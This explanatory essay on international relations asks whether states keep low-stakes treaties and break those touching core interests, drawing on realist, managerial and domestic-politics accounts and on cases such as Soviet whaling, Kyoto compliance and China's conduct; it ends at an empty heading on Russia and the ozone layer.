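# Do states keep low-stakes international agreements and break high-stakes ones?

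## What compliance and salience mean

Many scholars of international relations hold that governments keep their agreements on minor matters and break the ones that touch their security or survival. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations body, votes on operating and safety rules for international flights, for example, and governments mostly follow them as routine because they all benefit from preventing collisions. By contrast, the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited the defences that the United States and the Soviet Union could build against each other's nuclear missiles. A government that cheated on that treaty undetected might have gained an edge over its rival in a nuclear war.

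The claim that states keep low-stakes agreements and break high-stakes ones matters more as agreements multiply. *On compliance* (Chayes and Chayes 1993), an influential article on why states keep treaties, cites a count of 10,189 treaties and other international agreements that the United States made between 1789 and 1979, 8,955 of them after 1932. *Compliance with International Agreements* (Simmons 1998), a review of the field, describes how international rules spread into economic, social, environmental and human-rights matters after the Second World War. If the claim is right, the good record of these many agreements is little evidence of how states treat the few that could decide a war.

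### Compliance

Simmons quotes the usual definition, from the political scientist Oran Young: compliance occurs when "the actual behavior of a given subject conforms to prescribed behavior". Non-compliance is a significant departure from the prescribed behavior. Motive doesn't matter, so a state that never wanted to do the forbidden thing complies just as fully as one that gave up something it badly wanted.

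People often confuse compliance with implementation, effectiveness and depth. Suppose that several countries agree to cut a pollutant by a tenth. A country implements the agreement when its parliament passes the necessary law, and complies if its factories then emit a tenth less. The agreement is effective if the lakes downwind recover. Its depth, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) use the word in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, is how far it makes a state depart from what it would have done without an agreement. If the factories were closing anyway, the agreement has almost no depth. Depth is the hardest of the four to observe because it requires a guess about what would have happened without the treaty. Downs and colleagues suggest using the situation at the time of signing or a projection of the earlier trend, and admit that either estimate is crude.

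Chayes and Chayes use whaling as an example of a treaty that failed even though its parties obeyed it. Fifteen states signed the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling in 1946, and the International Whaling Commission set catch limits under it. By their account, the parties complied fully with these limits, but the whale population crashed because the limits were too high.

Half of this turned out to be wrong. Ivashchenko and Clapham's *Too Much Is Never Enough* reconstructs Soviet whaling from once-secret industry reports and interviews with former whalers. It estimates that the Soviet Union killed 534,119 whales and left 178,726 of them out of its reports to the Commission. In the Antarctic, Soviet fleets killed 48,721 humpbacks, but the Soviet Union reported 2,710. Many people at the Commission knew that the fleets were whaling illegally, but probably not on what scale.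 The industry's reports stayed secret until the 1990s, so Chayes and Chayes had little way of knowing the numbers when they wrote.

The Commission did set its limits too high, and within its first decade observers could see many whale populations declining. Even a fleet that kept to every quota would have helped to deplete them. Judgments of the Commission's effectiveness also depend on when they are made. *Almost Saving Whales* (2012), an essay on the Commission, counts whaling regulation as a tremendous success because hunting has fallen steeply since its peak in the 1960s and almost all species are out of danger of extinction.

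The corrected story is awkward for the claim that states keep low-stakes agreements. The Soviet Union badly needed fats and oils after the war, but the major expansion of its whaling began only in 1959, and whales hardly seem a core interest of a nuclear superpower. Ivashchenko and Clapham blame the planning system, which often set high production targets without regard to how many whales remained. Cheating was also easy. *What's the catch?*, a paper on Japanese sperm-whale data, points out that nobody could verify a catch report until the Commission introduced international observers in 1972. So a great power broke a low-stakes agreement for about thirty years, and compliance looked fine to outsiders partly because the Soviet Union supplied the data on its own catches.

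The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set greenhouse-gas targets for 38 industrialised and formerly communist countries, is a clearer case of full compliance. In *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016) examined the final emissions data for 2008–2012 and found that every participating country had complied. Nine of the 36 full participants emitted more than their targets and covered the gap with carbon units, as the protocol allowed. Together the countries beat their combined target by an average of 2.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year.

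Most of this overachievement owed nothing to the treaty. Shishlov and colleagues attribute 2.2 billion tonnes of it to "hot air", the surplus allowances that formerly communist countries held because their heavy industry had collapsed after 1990, the base year for most targets. They did not measure the effect of domestic climate policies, so the protocol may still have influenced some governments. The compliance record also looks better because the United States never ratified the protocol and Canada withdrew from it. Neither choice counts as a breach, since a state may decline to join a treaty or leave it lawfully.

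Nobody has a trustworthy figure for how often states comply overall. The international lawyer Louis Henkin wrote that almost all nations observe almost all of their obligations almost all of the time. Chayes and Chayes, who are sympathetic to this view, note that people keep repeating it without evidence. They ask how a count would treat Iraq, which respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia but invaded Iran and Kuwait. Respecting a border is not an event one can count. Simmons describes the same problem as a missing denominator. Rulings by courts and trade panels are easier to count, but the governments that accept a court's authority are probably the ones already willing to comply. A usable figure has to cover a single agreement or a well-defined set of them, and even then someone must decide how large a departure is "significant".

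### Two meanings of salience

Scholars often restate the claim in terms of salience, saying that states keep low-salience commitments and break high-salience ones. But they use "salience" to mean two different things.

Salience can mean stakes, or how much an issue bears on a government's security, territory, economy or hold on power. Hensel, Mitchell and colleagues use the term in roughly this way in *Bones of contention*, a comparison of disputes over land, sea and rivers. In *Issue indivisibility and territorial claims*, Hensel and Mitchell include non-material stakes, such as ties of identity and attachment to historical possessions, homelands and sacred sites.

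Salience can also mean public attention, or how much the press and voters notice an issue. The reference entry *Issue salience (Public Diplomacy)* says researchers in this tradition mostly measure it by counting how often the news mentions a topic. Attention matters to compliance because it changes who is watching. *Audience, agenda setting, and issue salience in international negotiations* argues that only interest groups and a small attentive public follow an obscure issue, but that as attention grows, ordinary voters join the audience that can punish a government.

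Some definitions of salience could fit either sense. Viehrig (2014) defines it as the urgency or importance of an issue, which can be assessed for decision-makers, parties or parliaments, among others. Jäger, Oppermann and colleagues, in *The salience of foreign affairs issues in the German Bundestag*, surveyed every member of the German parliament about how important they considered foreign policy issues, a measure closer to stakes as politicians see them. Chayes and Chayes say they are writing about agreements of "relatively high political salience" in fields such as security, economics and the environment, a phrase that would also fit either sense.

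Stakes and public attention often rise together, as in a war scare, but each can occur without the other. In October 1962, to help end the Cuban missile crisis, the United States privately assured the Soviet Union that it would remove its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey. The stakes were extremely high, but the promise drew no public attention because almost nobody knew of it. The missiles were gone by the following spring. By contrast, when the Whaling Commission voted for a moratorium on commercial hunting in 1982, campaigns to save whales had a mass following in Britain and the United States, but the stakes for both governments were low because neither country had a commercial whaling industry left to protect.

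High stakes without public attention are probably more common than the reverse. Viehrig remarks that governments make most foreign policy decisions behind closed doors, without taking public opinion into account. A finding about one sense of salience therefore does not carry over to the other. High stakes can give a government a reason to cheat, while heavy public attention can deter it, so the two might well have opposite effects on compliance.

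### High and low politics

An older distinction, between high and low politics, sorts issues by subject. High politics covers matters that affect the state's survival, chiefly national and international security, while low politics covers economic, social and cultural affairs. The terms probably date from the Cold War, when nuclear weapons made it fairly obvious which disputes could destroy a state. The French realist Raymond Aron relied on the same distinction when he wrote, in a line Simmons quotes, that "one does not judge international law by peaceful periods and secondary problems".

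An issue's subject is a poor measure of its stakes, because economic problems can bring down a government faster than many military ones. In the early 1950s, for instance, the International Monetary Fund decided that it could make a country's drawings on its resources depend on that country's economic performance, which is a serious constraint for a government that has run out of foreign currency. Simmons observes that by the mid-1980s it had become hard to treat economic, social and environmental issues as secondary, because peace held so firmly among the developed countries.

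Security also has many rules that are easy to keep. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which barred nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, dealt with as grave a subject as any. Yet Young, in explaining why states kept it without any means of enforcement, conceded that they had only extremely weak incentives to break it. In that respect it is more like the aviation rules than a limit on missile defences. The gravity of a subject differs from the temptation to break a particular rule about it, and the label "high politics" describes at best the gravity.

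Stakes also vary within a single category. Hensel and colleagues score salience twice, once for the general type of issue and once for the specific thing in dispute, because an uninhabited strip of land and a national homeland both count as "territory". Stakes differ between governments too. Weiss and Wallace (2021), in *Domestic Politics, China's Rise, and the Future of the Liberal International Order*, use the term centrality for how closely an authoritarian government thinks an issue affects its own survival, which nobody can determine from a treaty's subject alone.

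### Three versions of the claim

People who say that states break high-stakes agreements can mean three different things, described below. All three concern stakes. Whether public attention helps or hurts compliance is a separate question.

- Weak version: compliance varies from issue to issue.
- Middle version: compliance falls as the stakes rise, other things equal.
- Strong version: agreements never bind a state on its core interests, the few aims that it will not trade away.

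The weak version is almost certainly true but not very informative. The Soviet whaling fleets and the Kyoto participants differ enough to support it, and it would still be true even if states cheated mainly on trivial matters.

The middle version is the one worth arguing about, but its "other things equal" condition is hard to meet. An arms treaty may differ from an aviation rule in stakes, but also in depth, in the number of parties and in how easily the parties can check on each other. Anyone who simply compared compliance rates would attribute the effects of all these differences to stakes. The error could be large. In whaling, the lack of inspection probably did far more damage to compliance than the importance of the issue.

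The strong version claims that agreements fail on core interests every time, so one clear counterexample would disprove it. That would be a government that held back on a core interest because of an agreement, when it would otherwise have gone ahead. Compliance alone is not enough, since the government may never have wanted to do the forbidden thing. A single breach, however dramatic, does not prove the strong version. If analysts identify core interests by looking at which commitments a government refused to honour, the strong version becomes true by definition. Chayes and Chayes make a related complaint about the older idea that states keep treaties only when it suits them, arguing that no calculus can test it without circularity. Analysts can avoid this problem by using a government's statements and earlier conduct to settle what its core interests are before looking at whether it complied.

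Scholars fall into three main camps on why states keep or break agreements. Realists, who explain state behavior by power and interest, expect governments to keep agreements while their interests coincide and to drop them when the agreements conflict with an important interest. The managerial school, best known through Chayes and Chayes, attributes most breaches to vague treaty language, limited administrative capacity and changed circumstances, and relatively few to deliberate cheating. Advocates of enforcement, including Downs and colleagues, reply that compliance looks good mainly because states sign agreements that require little of them, and that more demanding agreements will need a credible threat of punishment.

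## The view that states break agreements that touch their core interests

Realists accept that governments keep most of their agreements. Hans Morgenthau, whose *Politics Among Nations* (1948) became the best-known realist textbook, accepted that states had rigorously observed international law in most cases over its four hundred years, according to E-IR, an international relations website. He put this down to convenience. A government protects the foreign diplomats in its capital because it wants its own diplomats to be safe abroad, and it honours a trade treaty because it wants the goods, so nobody has to force it to do either.

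Morgenthau thought governments put power ahead of law in a small number of important cases, where obeying a rule would leave a country weaker against its rivals. He also described many rules as "so vague and ambiguous and so qualified by conditions and reservations" that states keep a great deal of freedom (quoted in E-IR's *E.H. Carr, Hans J. Morgenthau, and International Law*).

The full argument concerns stakes rather than public attention, and runs roughly as follows:

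1. No world government protects states from each other, so every government has to look after its own survival and puts that first.
2. Some issues bear on survival much more than others.
3. A government that breaks an agreement may lose trade, goodwill and reputation, but these losses do not grow in step with what it stands to gain.
4. On the gravest issues the gains therefore exceed the losses, and governments break their word.

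In *The False Promise of International Institutions*, the political scientist John Mearsheimer (1994) assumes that no authority stands above states, that every state can harm others, that no state can be sure what others intend, and that states want above all to survive and plan rationally to do so. He concludes that states will fear each other, rely on themselves and try to gain power relative to their rivals. A state might therefore reject a treaty that benefits both sides because the other would gain more. Cheating is also more dangerous in military matters than in trade. A country that loses money to a dishonest trading partner can stop trading, but a country that disarms while its rival secretly rearms may be defeated before it can rebuild its forces.

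Slenzok argues in *What Is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism* that Mearsheimer neglects economics and so treats survival as an absolute goal. Governments do seem to trade a little safety for other things, as when they spend money on pensions instead of more soldiers. So a treaty that saves a lot of money might be worth a small risk. Keohane and Martin (1995) also object in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* that policymakers keep investing in institutions that supposedly achieve little. Mearsheimer answers that American policymakers dislike realism and are blind to its lessons, an explanation Keohane and Martin found hard to accept.

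The weakest part of the argument is the claim that penalties don't keep up with the stakes. Suppose a government could earn $50 million by breaking a fishing agreement but would lose $200 million in trade when other countries retaliated. It would comply. If breaking an arms treaty could decide a war, the same $200 million would hardly matter. But other countries would respond differently to the two breaches. A rival that discovered secret missiles would build more of its own, and the cheating government would lose the treaty's protection. That loss grows with the stakes. Penalties fail to keep up mainly when a government can achieve breakout, meaning that it wins a lasting advantage by cheating or leaving before the others can respond.

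The American law professors Goldsmith and Posner (2005) reach a similar conclusion from different premises in *The Limits of International Law*. They argue that states make and keep international law only as far as it serves their interests. They use the idea of a repeated game, in which each side keeps a rule because breaking it would end the other's future cooperation. One of their examples, described in the Washington Examiner's *Rules For Nations*, is the safety of diplomats in the Cold War. Moscow and Washington each had an embassy at risk in the other's capital, so each had reason to leave the other's diplomats alone whatever the law required.

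In this theory, high stakes do not by themselves make states break agreements. Two rivals could keep a nuclear weapons treaty for decades if both continued to benefit. Goldsmith and Posner (2021), in *The Limits of International Law Fifteen Years Later*, deny that they are realists in the usual sense, and expect violations when power shifts or governments change their view of their interests. They also think that governments often anticipate these changes and renegotiate. Their theory supports the claim about core interests only if we also assume that interests diverge more often when the stakes are high.

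Looking back in 2021, Goldsmith and Posner contrasted breaches of major rules, such as Russia's annexation of Crimea and the American stretching of the right of self-defence, with a huge amount of lower-level law that still worked normally. They describe that law as mostly bilateral and "mostly unstudied", so their claim that it works normally rests on impression. In *The Promise of International Law*, a review of their 2005 book, Andrew Guzman accepts their premise that states are rational but disputes their conclusion. He argues that a rational state values a reputation for keeping its word, which gives it a reason to comply that Goldsmith and Posner underrate.

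### Centrality and heterogeneity

Mearsheimer, like Goldsmith and Posner, mostly treats a state as a single actor with a single set of interests. Weiss and Wallace instead ask what a government needs to do to stay in power. A government can fall even if the state survives. China would still exist if Taiwan became formally independent, but the political scientist Susan Shirk, whom they quote, describes a widespread belief that the Communist Party's leaders would fall if they did not fight to prevent it.

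Weiss and Wallace base their account of centrality on the insecurity of authoritarian rulers, who can lose power at any time. Such a government can repress discontent, or it can perform, which means changing policy, compensating people who lose out or making speeches that please people. Repression is more likely to backfire on more central issues, so the government relies more on performance. If foreigners then demand a concession on such an issue, giving way makes the government look as if it is failing at what justifies its rule. They therefore expect governments to act alone more readily on central issues and to resist outside pressure.

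Since the late 1970s, they argue, the Chinese Communist Party has based its claim to rule on nationalism, economic growth and public safety. Nationalism matters partly because nationalist movements overthrew the two previous Chinese regimes. Growth replaced communist doctrine as the measure of success after Mao's death in 1976. Public safety covers disease, disaster, crime and terrorism, and failures there can also endanger the party. When the government hid the danger of the SARS outbreak in 2002–2003, it set off what one scholar called the leadership's worst crisis since the Tiananmen protests of 1989.

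Heterogeneity, the second variable, is how divided a country is over an issue. A divided country takes longer to negotiate, has to compensate those who lose, and often carries out only part of what its leaders agree to. But division also makes compromise less dangerous, since no united public stands ready to punish the government. The two variables give the following picture of China's dealings abroad:

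| Issue | Centrality | Heterogeneity | China's conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | High | Low | Opposes Taiwan's official participation in international organisations; staged missile exercises in 1995 |
| Internet governance | High | High | Promotes state control abroad; enforces it unevenly at home |
| Climate | High | High | Resisted binding targets in 2009; made its first commitment to stop emissions growing in 2014 |
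| Peacekeeping | Low | Low | Moved from opposition in the 1970s to active contribution |
| Weapons proliferation | Low | High | Helped with the 2015 Iran nuclear deal; failed to stop exports of missile technology to Iran |

China's rigidity is clearest on Taiwan. Beijing gives economic aid only to countries that accept that there is one China, and it has forced airlines and the Marriott hotel chain to avoid describing Taiwan as a country on their websites.

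Control of the internet matters for a similar reason, since Chinese leaders have described the online struggle for public support as a question of the party's "survival or extinction". At United Nations talks on information security, China worked with Russia to strengthen the language on state sovereignty. But many people in China wanted an open internet. The government tolerated widespread use of software that bypassed its censorship, and public and business opposition frustrated a plan to require filtering software on new computers.

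China has been much more flexible on peacekeeping. By the end of 2018 it was contributing more than 2,500 troops and military experts to United Nations missions, according to *China's Internalization of the Liberal International Order* (Machado, 2022). It also dropped its opposition to the "responsibility to protect", a doctrine under which other countries may intervene to stop genocide and similar crimes. But after the 2011 intervention in Libya led to the killing of its ruler, Muammar al-Qaddafi, China took a harder line against interventions that could bring down a government. An issue that had mattered little to the party apparently mattered more once it raised the possibility of regime change.

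Centrality mainly measures stakes, but it also reflects public attention, because Weiss and Wallace expect central issues to arouse the public more easily. It would therefore be hard to use their cases to separate the effects of stakes from those of public attention.

### China's changing position on climate

Climate policy affects two of China's core interests, economic growth and public health, which can conflict. Limits on carbon threaten growth, but the coal that produces much of China's carbon dioxide also produces smog, which threatens public health. China put growth first at the Copenhagen summit in December 2009 and opposed binding targets. Weiss and Wallace quote a judgment that its behaviour there "appeared calculated to frustrate progress".

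The government had meanwhile tried to keep people from learning how bad the air was. In 2007 Chinese officials pressed the World Bank to remove an estimate that pollution killed 750,000 people a year in China. Hiding the pollution became harder after April 2008, when the American embassy in Beijing began to measure fine particles and publish the results hourly on Twitter. In the autumn of 2011 the embassy's readings exceeded the top of its scale while the city government was calling the air "slightly polluted". Pan Shiyi, a property developer with more than 16 million followers on the social network Weibo, ran a poll in which over 90 percent of 40,000 respondents wanted the government to monitor fine particles. Within days, Premier Wen Jiabao conceded that monitoring needed to improve, and by the end of 2012 stations in dozens of cities were broadcasting hourly figures.

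Xi Jinping later said that badly handled environmental problems most easily set off "mass incidents", the party's term for protests. In November 2014 he and President Barack Obama announced a climate deal in which China promised for the first time to stop its emissions from growing, by 2030. China's support then helped the 2015 Paris conference succeed.

Economic growth became a priority again in 2018, when a trade war with the United States and tighter credit slowed China's economy. The government loosened its rules on industrial pollution, factories around Beijing raised their output, and the smog returned that winter.

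Weiss and Wallace conclude that China's climate leadership was largely a by-product of domestic priorities. That seems right but incomplete, because other things changed as well. Xi had replaced the leaders of the Copenhagen period, and China's solar and wind companies stood to gain from a shift to clean energy. The case also fits poorly with the claim that high stakes lead to broken agreements. Climate policy was central in 2009, 2014 and 2018, and the party's fear for its own position helped produce the most cooperative of the three episodes. The loosening in 2018 also did not break the promise to Obama, which set a date that was still twelve years away.

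### How many agreements did China break?

China was stubborn in the Taiwan and internet cases, but it didn't break an agreement in either. It had made no promise to let Taiwan into international organisations, and its campaign for state control of the internet was an attempt to shape rules still under discussion. Governments can also protect an interest by staying out of a treaty. China refused to join the 1997 Ottawa Treaty banning landmines because its army wanted to keep using them.

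China's treatment of Hong Kong comes closer to a breach on a core interest. China made commitments about the territory's future in the 1984 Joint Declaration with Britain. In 2020 it imposed a national security law that many people thought had ended Hong Kong's autonomy, and Britain accused it of violating the declaration. The Chinese ambassador replied that China had always upheld its international obligations and that "one country, two systems" came from Deng Xiaoping, not from the declaration. China's rejection of the 2016 arbitral award on the South China Sea is the other obvious candidate.

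Machado studies compliance more directly and distinguishes three degrees of what he calls internalization. A state that has not internalized a norm does not comply with it to any significant degree. A state that has partially internalized it mostly complies, but stops when compliance would harm its interests. A state that has fully internalized it complies even then. Machado finds that China has partially internalized the norms of sovereignty and the market but has not internalized human rights. He concludes that China complies more than many people assume, but selectively.

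His evidence on sovereignty is mixed. China had not gone to war since 1979, and apart from border clashes with India he finds little use of force abroad. However, he does not think China has fully internalized the norm, because it rejects outside settlement of its own territorial disputes. Sovereignty is also one of the core interests he identifies, and China defends it so strongly because it protects the party from foreign interference. This interest therefore gives China a reason to keep some rules and defy others.

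### The problem of circularity

All of these accounts risk treating a breach as proof that a core interest was at stake. Goldsmith and Posner avoid one version of this problem by excluding any preference for obeying international law from their definition of a state's interests, because explaining compliance by a preference for compliance would explain nothing. But they also assume that a state's interest is whatever its leaders prefer, and they report that some critics called this too flexible. Leaders' preferences are hard to observe except through what leaders do, so a breach could still be used as evidence of the interest that is supposed to explain it.

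Machado has a better safeguard. He first works out China's interests from official documents, Xi's speeches and other scholars' work, and only then examines its compliance. But the interests he identifies (security, sovereignty and development) are very broad. Development includes economic growth, the state's role in the economy, foreign trade and a peaceful international environment. Almost any breach, and a great deal of compliance, would serve one of these interests.

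Weiss and Wallace also look for evidence outside the breach itself, in how the party justifies its rule. Ranking particular issues is harder. After *A World Safe for Autocracy* (Weiss 2021), a talk at Harvard, someone asked Weiss how central the disputed Himalayan border was. She replied that, as a matter of territory, it had to be somewhat central, but less so than Taiwan or Hong Kong. She added that the government had kept the dispute out of public view and had not reported the deaths of Chinese soldiers there until months later. This reasoning isn't fully circular, because she relied on publicity and not on whether China kept an agreement, but it still judged the issue's importance partly by how the government handled it.

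An issue's centrality can also change. During China's negotiations to join the World Trade Organization, the telecommunications industry won protection by arguing that foreign internet companies would spread propaganda and help dissidents, which turned a commercial interest into a question of sovereignty. Weiss and Wallace acknowledge that centrality can change. This probably makes their account more realistic, but it also lets an analyst easily explain away a failed prediction by saying that an issue's centrality changed. In the climate case, an analyst who knew the three pillars in 2009 could not have predicted from them which would prevail in 2014.

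### Concessions on central issues

Weiss and Wallace accept that governments make concessions on central issues, especially when an agreement helps them with another such issue. They cite the political scientist Taylor Fravel, who showed that China made territorial concessions to several neighbours to strengthen its control over minority populations near the borders. Weiss told a Harvard audience that these compromises clustered in the 1960s and early 1990s, when China thought neighbouring governments could help seal the frontier. She doubts that the same bargain would appeal to Beijing, which now sees foreigners as part of the problem in its border regions, and she notes that the remaining disputes are the hardest.

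These settlements are evidence that states can reach agreements on core interests. They are weaker evidence that such agreements can restrain a government, since China gained security from them and may have kept them for that reason.

Weiss has since restated the framework in a Stanford seminar, which APARC's *A World Safe for Autocracy* summarises. Its pillars are now sovereignty, security and development, and she speaks of contested issues where she and Wallace wrote of heterogeneity. She argues that pressure over Taiwan tends to backfire, so mutual restraint is more promising. On issues that are central but contested, outsiders can strengthen one domestic group against another. American-led pressure helped to speed up the rise of China's currency between 2005 and 2012, though Beijing also had to compensate the exporters it hurt. An issue's importance therefore doesn't settle how a government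 will respond, and a treaty on an important issue has a better chance if a powerful domestic group wants it.

### How far this applies to democracies

Weiss and Wallace developed their framework for authoritarian states but think it could apply to others, and they say all states pick and choose which international rules to uphold. Mazarr, Heath and Cevallos (2018) agree that China isn't unusual in this respect. In *China and the International Order*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, they observe that China has demanded exceptions to the rules when it sees vital interests at stake, "like the United States and other major powers".

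The mechanism doesn't apply as easily to democracies. A Chinese leader who misjudges a central issue may endanger the party's hold on power, while an American president who does so may lose an election, after which the party can try again. Democratic leaders should therefore have less to fear from a single concession, although they may have to satisfy smaller groups of voters whose concerns have little to do with national survival.

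Weiss and Wallace's own account of the United States relies much more on who holds office. They describe the Trump administration's withdrawals from agreements on climate, arms control, health and trade as a choice, and think a Clinton administration would have been more likely to work through existing institutions. A contrary view on Rorotoko, a website where scholars discuss their own books, is that every nation breaks international law when it gains more than it loses by doing so, and that Barack Obama's decision to continue many of George W. Bush's policies was therefore no surprise. American policy sometimes changes with the president and sometimes does not, so a theory based on lasting core interests can explain only part of it. Also, a state that lawfully withdraws from an agreement has not broken it.

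### Breaches on minor issues

Some of the clearest breaches in Weiss and Wallace's article matter little to the Chinese Communist Party's survival. In 2018 investigators traced a rise in CFC-11, a chemical that destroys the ozone layer, to factories in China. The Montreal Protocol, to which China is a party, bans production of CFC-11, but the replacement cost more and worked less well. Weiss and Wallace attribute China's failure to stop missile exports to Iran to Chinese companies and other actors below the national government. In both cases, some people inside China had a strong interest in breaking the commitment even though the state's own interest in doing so was weak.

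Divisions within a country (heterogeneity) explain these cases better than the issue's importance to its leaders (centrality). Officials below the national level may ignore orders because their careers depend on growth, and companies learn to appear compliant. When a country carries out only part of an agreement, foreign governments may therefore be unable to tell whether its leaders negotiated in bad faith or could not control their own factories.

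## The view that most breaches have other causes

Chayes and Chayes, the leading members of the managerial school, attribute most breaches to unclear rules, weak capacity and the time states need to make changes. They therefore recommend talks, clearer drafting and practical help, with sanctions only for flagrant cases.

The managerial view competes directly with the core-interest view because Chayes and Chayes apply it to agreements of "relatively high political salience", including security agreements. Many of their examples come from Cold War nuclear treaties, where the stakes were extremely high.

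### Why governments might comply by default

Their first argument is that officials have too little time to keep reconsidering whether a treaty still benefits their state. Once a treaty has been turned into instructions, departments follow it routinely, and anyone who proposes an outright violation has to persuade colleagues who would rather follow the rule.

Governments also shape treaties to suit their interests before they sign. Before the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, the American negotiating position needed clearance from the Commerce and Energy departments, the Environmental Protection Agency, NASA and several White House offices. The agencies most likely to object to a treaty have usually had their say before it takes effect.

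Chayes and Chayes also argue that states feel obliged to obey the law. They imagine the Soviet Union building a missile defence system. Without the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States would have responded with its own system or some other military move. If the system had breached the treaty, they expect the Soviet Union would have met hostility across the board and cooperation would have suffered for a long time.

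This example doesn't prove much about obligation, since a government that fears such a reaction is still weighing consequences. The argument from routine is weaker where core interests are involved. Chayes and Chayes say that organisations save their attention for "the most urgent and pressing matters", which include core interests, so a government with a great deal at stake will probably reconsider whether to comply. Routine therefore explains compliance with aviation rules much better than compliance with a missile treaty, which is roughly the split that the core-interest view predicts.

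Chayes and Chayes call states' tendency to comply a background assumption. They don't claim to have proved it, but adopt it because it helps people who want to improve compliance. They do cite one count by the political scientist Robert Keohane, who went through two hundred years of American foreign relations and found only forty "theoretically interesting" cases in which a commitment was inconvenient enough to raise a serious question of whether to comply. That may mean that deliberate breach is rare, or that American governments rarely promised anything inconvenient.

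### Unclear rules, weak capacity and slow change

World trade rules forbade import quotas, but in the Nixon years American steelmakers wanted protection from Japanese steel. American trade lawyers devised an arrangement in which Japanese producers nominally volunteered to sell less. It is hard to say whether this broke the rules. The first American-Soviet agreement limiting nuclear missiles raised a similar question. It banned deliberate concealment, and the United States put opaque shelters over its missile silos while it worked on them.

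Chayes and Chayes use such cases to show that honest observers can disagree about whether a breach has occurred. But states' interests still matter in these cases. The Nixon administration knew what it wanted and looked for a reading of the rules that allowed it, and the unclear rule let it pursue its interest without an open breach.

Weak capacity is a better alternative to the core-interest view. Any state can refrain from exploding a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere, because only states do that. But to cut sulphur pollution, a government must control power stations and drivers, which takes inspectors, money and technical knowledge. Simmons describes a comparison of how nine countries performed under five environmental agreements, which found that administrative capacity was crucial. The problem also arises in security. Iraq bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany for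 its secret nuclear weapons programme, although both governments had promised to control such exports and were probably among the most able to do so.

Time matters because many treaties require changes that no government could make at once. The American-Soviet START treaty allowed seven years for its cuts in nuclear weapons, so an observer could have learned little about compliance after two. Chayes and Chayes apply the same reasoning to human rights treaties, which they see as the start of a long process, but they concede that some governments joined with no serious intention of complying.

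### Tolerating some breaches

Chayes and Chayes compare treaties to speed limits. Police on American motorways mostly ignore drivers who go ten miles an hour too fast, and the system survives. Chayes and Chayes agree that governments are somewhat stricter about security treaties, because each side relies so heavily on the other, but they point to a serious breach that the United States tolerated for years.

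The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required early-warning radars to stand on the edge of a country's territory and face outward. The Soviet Union built one near Krasnoyarsk, about seven hundred kilometres from the nearest border, facing northeast across Siberia. The United States complained repeatedly and made progress on new arms agreements conditional on resolving the issue, but never seriously considered leaving the treaty. The Soviet government said that the radar tracked objects in space, but eventually admitted the breach and agreed to eliminate the radar.

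Chayes and Chayes see this as an example of management, because years of argument removed every excuse until the Soviet Union had to choose between obeying the rule and openly defying it. The treaty's stakes were high, so the case counts against the strong version of the core-interest claim, but only somewhat. Chayes and Chayes themselves say that the radar didn't threaten the basic bargain, under which neither side would deploy a missile defence. The Soviet Union gave up something of limited military value, and the United States was holding back agreements that Moscow wanted.

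### What Henkin's claim shows

Henkin's remark that nations rarely break their obligations is the best-known summary of this optimism. Even if he is right, a state with 1,000 obligations, ten of which affect its core interests, could break all ten and still keep 99 percent of its obligations. His claim is therefore compatible even with the strong version of the core-interest view. Morgenthau gave much the same account of states' record of compliance and remained a realist.

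The claim also doesn't establish why states comply. Simmons points out that governments tend to make agreements that fit what they were willing to do anyway, and Downs and colleagues base their reply to the managerial school on this point. If Henkin is right, a government can reasonably rely on ordinary treaties without planning to punish each breach, but it would be unwise to conclude from this that it can rely on a missile treaty in the same way.

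### Fair rules and domestic law

Some scholars explain compliance by the qualities of the rules themselves. Thomas Franck, an international lawyer, argued in 1990 that states feel a pull towards obeying rules they regard as legitimate. He judged legitimacy by properties of the rule, such as its clarity and its fit with other rules, because defining legitimate rules as the ones states obey would be circular. On this view, a ban on all nuclear tests in the atmosphere should attract more compliance than a promise to show restraint. Roger Fisher, whose work Simmons also reviews, argued that people obey rules more readily when they match common ideas of fairness.

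Franck and the managerial school agree that vague rules make breaches more likely. Chayes and Chayes add that a detailed treaty, like a tax code, creates loopholes.

Harold Koh, an American law professor, argued in the 1990s that international rules gradually become part of domestic law and official habit. Governments, courts and private groups dispute what a rule means, and officials come to obey the prevailing interpretation as they obey any other law at home. Britain and the United States, for example, have written the international law of war into their military handbooks, so a soldier who follows orders is usually also following the treaties.

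Simmons doubts how much this proves. A country that easily absorbs an international rule might have behaved the same way without it, and a country is unlikely to comply much with a rule that clashes with its legal traditions. There is some evidence that domestic law has limited a high-stakes programme. When the Reagan administration wanted a missile defence in space, Congress insisted that the tests respect the traditional reading of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and a legal unit in the Defense Department checked each test. But the unit's rules were secret, and Chayes and Chayes doubt that Washington would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms.

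### Who gains at home

The political scientist Xinyuan Dai studies how groups within a country enforce international agreements. In *Why Comply?* (2005), she starts from the premise that an agreement helps some of these groups and hurts others. She uses a game-theoretic model, a mathematical account of how players respond to each other, to argue that whether a government complies depends on each group's electoral weight and how well informed it is.

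A treaty that limits sulphur from power stations might give two million people downwind cleaner air and require a few power companies to buy expensive filters. If the residents can see that the government is letting the companies cheat, and enough of them would change their votes over it, the government has a reason to enforce the limit. Without measurements, the residents may never notice the cheating, while the companies know exactly what the filters cost. The government may then break a treaty that most voters would have wanted it to keep. International monitors can help without threatening punishment, by telling the residents what is happening.

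Democracy therefore doesn't always improve compliance. Dai (2006), in *The Conditional Nature of Democratic Compliance*, argues that its effect depends on the preferences and political strength of competing groups. Rickard (2010), in *Democratic differences*, similarly attributes differences in how well democracies keep world trade rules to how their politicians compete for votes. People who stand to lose when a government complies also influence its decisions. Duck of Minerva (2013), a blog written by political scientists, draws attention to a paper by Stephen Chaudoin on these people, whom accounts of how domestic pressure helps compliance tend to neglect.

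In Dai's account, compliance depends less on the stakes for the government as a whole than on who bears the costs and who is watching. Public attention helps when it informs the people who gain from compliance, but could do harm if it mainly rouses those who lose. This mechanism is probably weak for treaties on secret weapons, because voters can't see a hidden missile and the benefit of a treaty is spread over everybody.

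### Russia and the ozone layer

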